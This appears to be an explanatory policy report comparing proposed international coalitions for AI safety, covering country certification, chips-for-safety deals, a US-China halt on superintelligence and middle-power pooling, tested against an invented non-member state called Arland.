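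The testing network is the only AI coalition here that already does technical work on model safety, although it has no treaty. It passes the test in practice, even though its staff belong to national institutes. The UN's scientific panel also passes until its remit expires, but the dialogue does not, because it is only two meetings. Pax Silica's staff and money belong to the US government, so it is closer to an American programme with foreign partners, and a later administration could end it unilaterally.

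The September call and the Paris Declaration are statements. The declaration could lead to an institution if its signatories paid staff to run the shared collection of tests. The call could lead to one if its supporters offered a draft instead of asking all UN members to explore the idea.

The groups making the strictest demands have the least power to carry them out. The September call includes compulsory testing and verification, but neither the United States nor China has signed it. Each of these countries leads its own coalition, which promises growth or access to technology but does not restrain the country leading it.

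The AI coalitions have not yet split the world into two closed blocs. Georgia signed both the Council of Europe's convention and the WAICO agreement. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June, became a founding member of WAICO three weeks later and supported the call for control of frontier AI in September. CCTV News says that WAICO membership does not affect a country's cooperation with others, and Pax Silica did not prevent Kazakhstan from signing in Shanghai. Countries can easily belong to several groups while none requires much of its members, but this would become harder if the United States made access to advanced chips depend on leaving WAICO, or if two coalitions required incompatible tests.

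## Proposed designs for an AI coalition that can enforce its rules

None of the AI coalitions formed by December 2026 has announced a penalty for members that break its rules or for states that stay out. Researchers and policy institutes have proposed stronger coalitions, which would draw their leverage from access to members' markets, control of advanced chips, the combined power of the United States and China, or the pooled resources of middle powers.

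To compare the designs, suppose a coalition requires everyone in its member states to use only AI models that have passed its safety tests. Arland, an invented state, can train frontier models but declines to join. Its developers sell untested models for 40% less than tested ones of similar quality, and its government covers part of the difference because it wants the business.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

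*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify whole countries for compliance with safety standards. The idea comes partly from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets safety standards and audits how well governments supervise their airlines. If a government falls short, American regulators can bar its airlines from the United States.

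The AI version would work as follows:

1. A group of like-minded states founds the organisation and agrees on minimum standards. GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* suggests that a few major players could be enough to begin.
2. Each member requires licences for frontier models, for the companies that train them and for large data centres. Data centres may not sell computing power to unlicensed developers.
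3. The organisation examines each member's laws and its capacity to enforce them. National regulators inspect the companies, which keeps trade secrets away from foreign inspectors. A small state can ask the organisation to inspect companies on its behalf.
4. Members ban imports of products that contain AI from uncertified countries, or that companies made with it. They can also stop selling chips to those countries.
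5. An outsider joins by bringing its laws up to standard and passing the examination.

In the strongest version, a country must impose the trade bans to keep its certificate. This discourages free riding on enforcement, because a member that kept buying from Arland would risk losing access to other members' markets. Trager and colleagues admit that founders would need more political will to start this version. They also warn that the departure of one key state could lead others to leave.

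Suppose a coalition's members ban AI models from Arland, a country that has no certificate. Arland will join if the sales it loses are worth more than the cost of meeting the standards. Such a ban is easy to enforce in aviation, because aircraft have to land at airports where officials can see them, but harder for AI models, whose answers arrive over the internet. If a company could save 40 by secretly using Arland's model, and inspectors caught one such company in twenty, the fine would have to exceed 800, more than thirteen times what the company paid Arland, to make cheating unprofitable.

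Products made with AI are even harder to control. A factory in another country might use Arland's model to design a machine part, and nothing about the part would reveal it. Trager and colleagues accept that governments find software harder to control than physical goods, and say export controls will have to evolve.

Bayer (2025), in *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance*, suggests controlling the interfaces through which advanced models connect to other software. A global body, started by the European Union, would keep a register of these interfaces and could suspend the access of a developer that broke its rules. That might stop Arland from selling a service that runs on its own computers, but Arland could still publish its models for download, and companies in member states could then run them on their own machines. Bayer also wants every major state in the body,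 so her scheme is closer to a universal agreement than to a coalition.

Certification therefore depends heavily on members being able to tell which AI is behind the products and services they buy. Even with better detection, it would not cover military AI, because Trager and colleagues' proposal is only for civilian AI. A country could hold a valid certificate while its army trained a dangerous model. Trager and colleagues expect military arms control to be slower and think civilian rules could serve as a testing ground for it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) leaves out defence rules because governments often don't publish them, and outsiders can't tell an unpublished rule from one that doesn't exist. An organisation that tried to certify armies would have the same difficulty.

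Trager and colleagues wanted governments to agree on the proposed organisation's structure within six months of a global summit. Governments held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, two months after the final version of the proposal, but they have not founded such an organisation.

### Chips in return for safety rules

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a coalition founded by the United States and its democratic allies in Europe and Asia, which together contribute more than 90 per cent of the value of the chip supply chain. Members would commit to regulating their own frontier AI to a common safety standard, sharing its benefits with states that would otherwise miss out, and preventing outsiders from undermining the arrangement, mainly through export controls on chips and cloud computing.

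O'Keefe intends each commitment to support the others. The benefits would compensate members for the cost of regulation, and the export controls would keep outsiders from offering the same technology without following the rules. Most states willing to accept the terms could join, which makes the plan more open than Amodei's coalition of democracies.

National regulators would apply the standards. The coalition's own experts would inspect their work, members would review one another, and the most powerful members would also use their intelligence services. A member that failed to comply could be expelled and lose access to frontier hardware and software.

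Poorer members would help decide what they received. They might choose subsidised access to models, help adapting models to local needs, computing power to run them, or cash. O'Keefe warns that a state could accept shared chips or model weights and then leave with them. The founders could reduce that risk by keeping both at home and offering access over the internet, but this would make the recipients more dependent on the founders.

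In the invented case, the members first respond by refusing to sell chips to Arland. Suppose Arland begins with a tenth of the world's AI computing power and loses a quarter of its chips each year to wear and failure. After three years it would have 42 per cent of its original stock. If the world total kept growing 3.3-fold a year, Arland's share would fall from 10 to about 0.1 per cent. Its developers could no longer offer models close to the best, and fewer customers would want the models they did offer, whatever the price.

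Arland could still become more dangerous in absolute terms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds every year. After three years at that rate, Arland could use its remaining chips to train a model that today would require about eleven times the computing power Arland started with. Export controls would do much more to protect the coalition's lead than to protect its members from a dangerous model.

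The plan depends most on outsiders being unable to make competitive chips. If Arland could make its own, it might also sell them to countries that disliked the coalition's rules. O'Keefe acknowledges this risk with China, which is trying to build an independent chip industry. He writes that China's success would seriously weaken the coalition unless it admitted China. He also expects China to compete with the coalition by offering technology with fewer conditions.

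American policy would also have to be steady. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that divided countries into three groups (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Close allies faced almost no restrictions on chips, countries under arms embargoes such as China and Russia remained cut off, and most others fell in between. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May, before companies had to comply. The rule sorted countries mainly by their relationship with the United States, whereas O'Keefe would sort them by their safety rules. Still, a government would hesitate to rewrite its laws in return for chips if the next American president could withdraw the offer.

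### A halt led by the United States and China

Scher and colleagues of the MIRI Technical Governance Team drafted the most demanding of these designs. They want to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until researchers know how to do so safely, which could take decades. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that governed the agreement. They could add other powerful states to the council, and the coalition would try to recruit every country.

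The agreement would limit training by the amount of computation, measured in floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps that a chip performs.

| Computation used to train a model | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about four times the maximum compute permitted under this plan. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not train new ones on that scale. The plan is much stricter than the proposal by Trager and colleagues, which would have required developers to get a licence at the same threshold, 10²⁴.

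To check compliance, members would first find the world's AI chips, using sales records, electricity consumption data, informants and intelligence agencies. Owners of more than sixteen H100s or their equivalent, worth roughly $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in monitored facilities. Inspectors would initially need continuing physical access to the chips, but tamper-resistant devices attached to them might later do some of the monitoring.

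The agreement would also ban research aimed at more capable general AI. Scher and colleagues say they dislike this but consider it necessary, because better algorithms would defeat the limits on hardware. If the computation needed falls threefold a year, work that takes sixteen chips now would take about five after one year and two after two years. Without the ban, inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers. They think the ban is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do this work. Members would interview these researchers, protect whistleblowers and pay for former AI developers to move to safer research.

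The MIRI Technical Governance Team has separately proposed that the coalition offer countries that stay out supervised use of its computing clusters. It would also give poorer countries technical help and cover part of their costs. Countries that still refused would lose access to chips and manufacturing equipment, and members would ban their AI services. Members' citizens could not fund, teach or otherwise help banned research anywhere. If an outsider moved towards superintelligence, the coalition would escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks and then to seizing or disabling hardware. A member that wanted to leave would have twelve months to help neutralise its own AI clusters and would remain subject to the same measures afterwards.

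If Arland only sold models that it had already trained, the members would ban those models and cut off Arland's chip supply. They would face the same detection problems as the certification scheme, but on a smaller scale, because they would also be monitoring most of the computers that could run a large model. If Arland trained a more capable model, the members would have to decide quickly how far to escalate. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if both major AI powers stopped and nobody else did, the next competitor would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

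Arland would have no treaty obligation to stop, because it had not consented to one. Under the UN Charter, a state may use force against another only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. The United States and China could ask the Council to act, but Russia, France or Britain could veto the request. If Arland had nuclear weapons, the coalition might not dare to attack its data centres.

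The MIRI team cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how countries respond when a state pursues dangerous technology. North Korea is a discouraging example because it built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions. A nuclear agreement can survive one such failure, but by the team's own reasoning, an agreement on superintelligence could not.

The design's main assumption is that its founders believe superintelligence could destroy them, and believe it strongly enough to give up the race. Scher and colleagues say the political will for this does not exist. They propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, then adding restrictions as concern grows.

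MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues that governments would cooperate if they saw the threat clearly, and compares the plan to wartime alliances between rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union fought Germany together, and China's Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to resist Japan. These examples show why rivals might sign, but give less reason to expect the coalition to last. The longest of the essay's seven examples lasted ten years, and China's civil war resumed when the alliance against Japan ended. An AI halt might have to last several times as long, against a threat that had not yet appeared and that some members' own companies wanted to build.

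### A coalition that pools middle powers' resources

Many governments want to depend less on the United States and China, whatever those two countries agree to. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), no middle power can match American or Chinese AI on its own, but together they can keep meaningful control over their technology. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) says that middle powers increasingly recognise that they need to cooperate and that Britain should help them do it.

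The US embargo on Anthropic's newest models in June 2026 is evidence of this dependence. A country whose companies and public services rely on American models has no quick substitute if the American government cuts off access. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) says middle powers are also worried about how new models will affect their cybersecurity, and concludes from earlier crises that they are stronger together.

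Middle powers could pool computing power, purchasing and access to their markets. Each founder might contribute money or computing time to shared facilities, buy AI services jointly with the others, and require the same safety tests before a model could be sold to its public agencies. Auditors could check the contributions, and a joint testing centre could examine the models. A country that stayed out would not get access to the shared facilities or the better prices from joint buying, but it could join later by contributing its share and adopting the tests.

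In *AI Multilateralism*, Taylor and Tan propose a coalition whose members jointly own and govern computing power, data, models and evaluation. A small group of middle powers and public-interest partners would start with pilot projects in green energy trade, the valuation of nature and biological threat monitoring, and deliver them within 36 months. These projects would give members something useful before the coalition tried to regulate anyone.

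A tenth of the computing power outside the United States and China, equivalent to about 170,000 H100s, would be enough for serious safety research and useful public models, but leading developers have built larger clusters. The members would still need American-designed chips to expand. Pooling computing power could make an American embargo on models less harmful, but it would not protect the members from an embargo on chips. They would be better protected if the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan took part, because the United States also needs what those three supply.

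Arland's offer could break up this coalition, although it would at first look attractive because another supplier would reduce the coalition's dependence on the United States and China. Suppose ten members share a model that costs 1,000 a year to maintain, so each pays 100. Arland offers each of them a similar service for 60. If four accept, the other six must pay about 167 each, which makes Arland's offer even more attractive to them.

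The members could instead bargain as a single buyer and admit Arland's models only if they pass the coalition's tests. Sales to all ten members would bring Arland 600. If the tests cost it 150, it would keep 450, so it would accept them rather than lose the whole market. But if it expected eight members to buy the untested models anyway, it would refuse the tests, because it would expect to earn 480 without them.

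The coalition therefore relies on members turning down a cheaper product for the sake of independence or safety. They are more likely to do so soon after an embargo than five years later. Common purchasing rules would help, because a government could not quietly make its own deal. Even if the members stayed united, they would control only what they bought, and Arland could keep training whatever it liked and sell it elsewhere.

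Sebastian Mallaby, a historian of Google DeepMind, is more sceptical about how independent Europe can be. In *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (Chatham House, 2026), he argues that regulation is urgent but that Europe will have to follow the American lead.

### Whether both major AI powers must be founders

Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on guardrails against losing control of AI, but that it needs the United States and China on board. The hypothetical case supports his argument where the aim is to limit what anyone may build, because its result changes considerably if the state that stays out is the United States or China.

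| Design | If the United States stays out | If China stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Certification of countries | Members must exempt American AI or ban most of the leading models | Members can ban Chinese services, but not easily stop people from using downloaded models |
| Chips for safety rules | The coalition loses the designer of most AI chips | The coalition keeps its leverage until China can supply enough chips |
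| Halt to superintelligence | The agreement has no effect on the leading developers | The United States would have to stop while its main rival continued |
| Pooled resources | Members can set terms for what they buy, but still need American chips | Members can go ahead, though cheap Chinese models may tempt them |

Requiring both the United States and China as founders could mean waiting a very long time. Chatham House has explained why neither will accept an enforceable agreement at present. The United States can regulate its AI companies at home, and currently prefers to shield them. China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes.

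Supporters of a smaller start reply that middle powers can prepare standards and verification methods for the major AI powers to adopt later. Some of this work has begun. In April 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos model and showed that it could exploit security weaknesses. According to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), other countries were keen to learn from the institute. Britain planned to work with France, Germany and Canada, and to publish testing best practices that July.

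Verification is further behind. *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* recommends that the British government join existing projects and then start its own. Its author runs a Sheffield company that develops verification technology, and discloses the commercial interest. O'Keefe also describes early proposals for hardware that could show how someone had used a chip while revealing little else, although nobody yet knows whether it would withstand a determined government.

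Such hardware would address China's objection, because inspectors could confirm that a data centre was obeying a limit without seeing the model. It would not address the American objection to being regulated at all. Preparation by middle powers could therefore remove only one of the two obstacles, and only if China trusted the equipment. Britain and Canada share intelligence closely with the United States, so China would have reason to suspect anything they built. They could publish the designs and invite Chinese laboratories to look for flaws. They could also accept a Chinese state academy's July invitation to pool evaluation methods.

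The history of nuclear testing suggests that this kind of preparation can work. In 1976, when no comprehensive test ban was in sight, disarmament negotiators in Geneva acted on an initiative from Sweden, a middle power, and set up a group of scientific experts to study how countries could detect underground explosions together. The group ran several international trials of seismic monitoring before negotiators finished the test-ban treaty in 1996. But American and Soviet experts took part, which gave both governments reason to trust the results. The IAEA is a weaker precedent for middle powers, because the United States was one of the eight states that first drafted its statute.

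Trager and colleagues suggest that an agreement among a few states could also make a wider one easier to reach, because the few would have something to fall back on if the wider talks failed. A state that wanted influence over the standards would then have a reason to negotiate before others settled them. This would put more pressure on China, which wants a part in setting AI standards, than on an American government that does not want binding rules. American companies would feel pressure only if the small group's market was large enough for them to care about its tests.

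Krasodomski and those who support starting with fewer countries disagree less than they appear to. Middle powers can write tests and develop monitoring equipment without the United States or China, and Britain could bring the results to the G20 in 2027. A limit on training frontier models needs both countries, but middle powers could draft one now, with a minimum participation clause that names them both.
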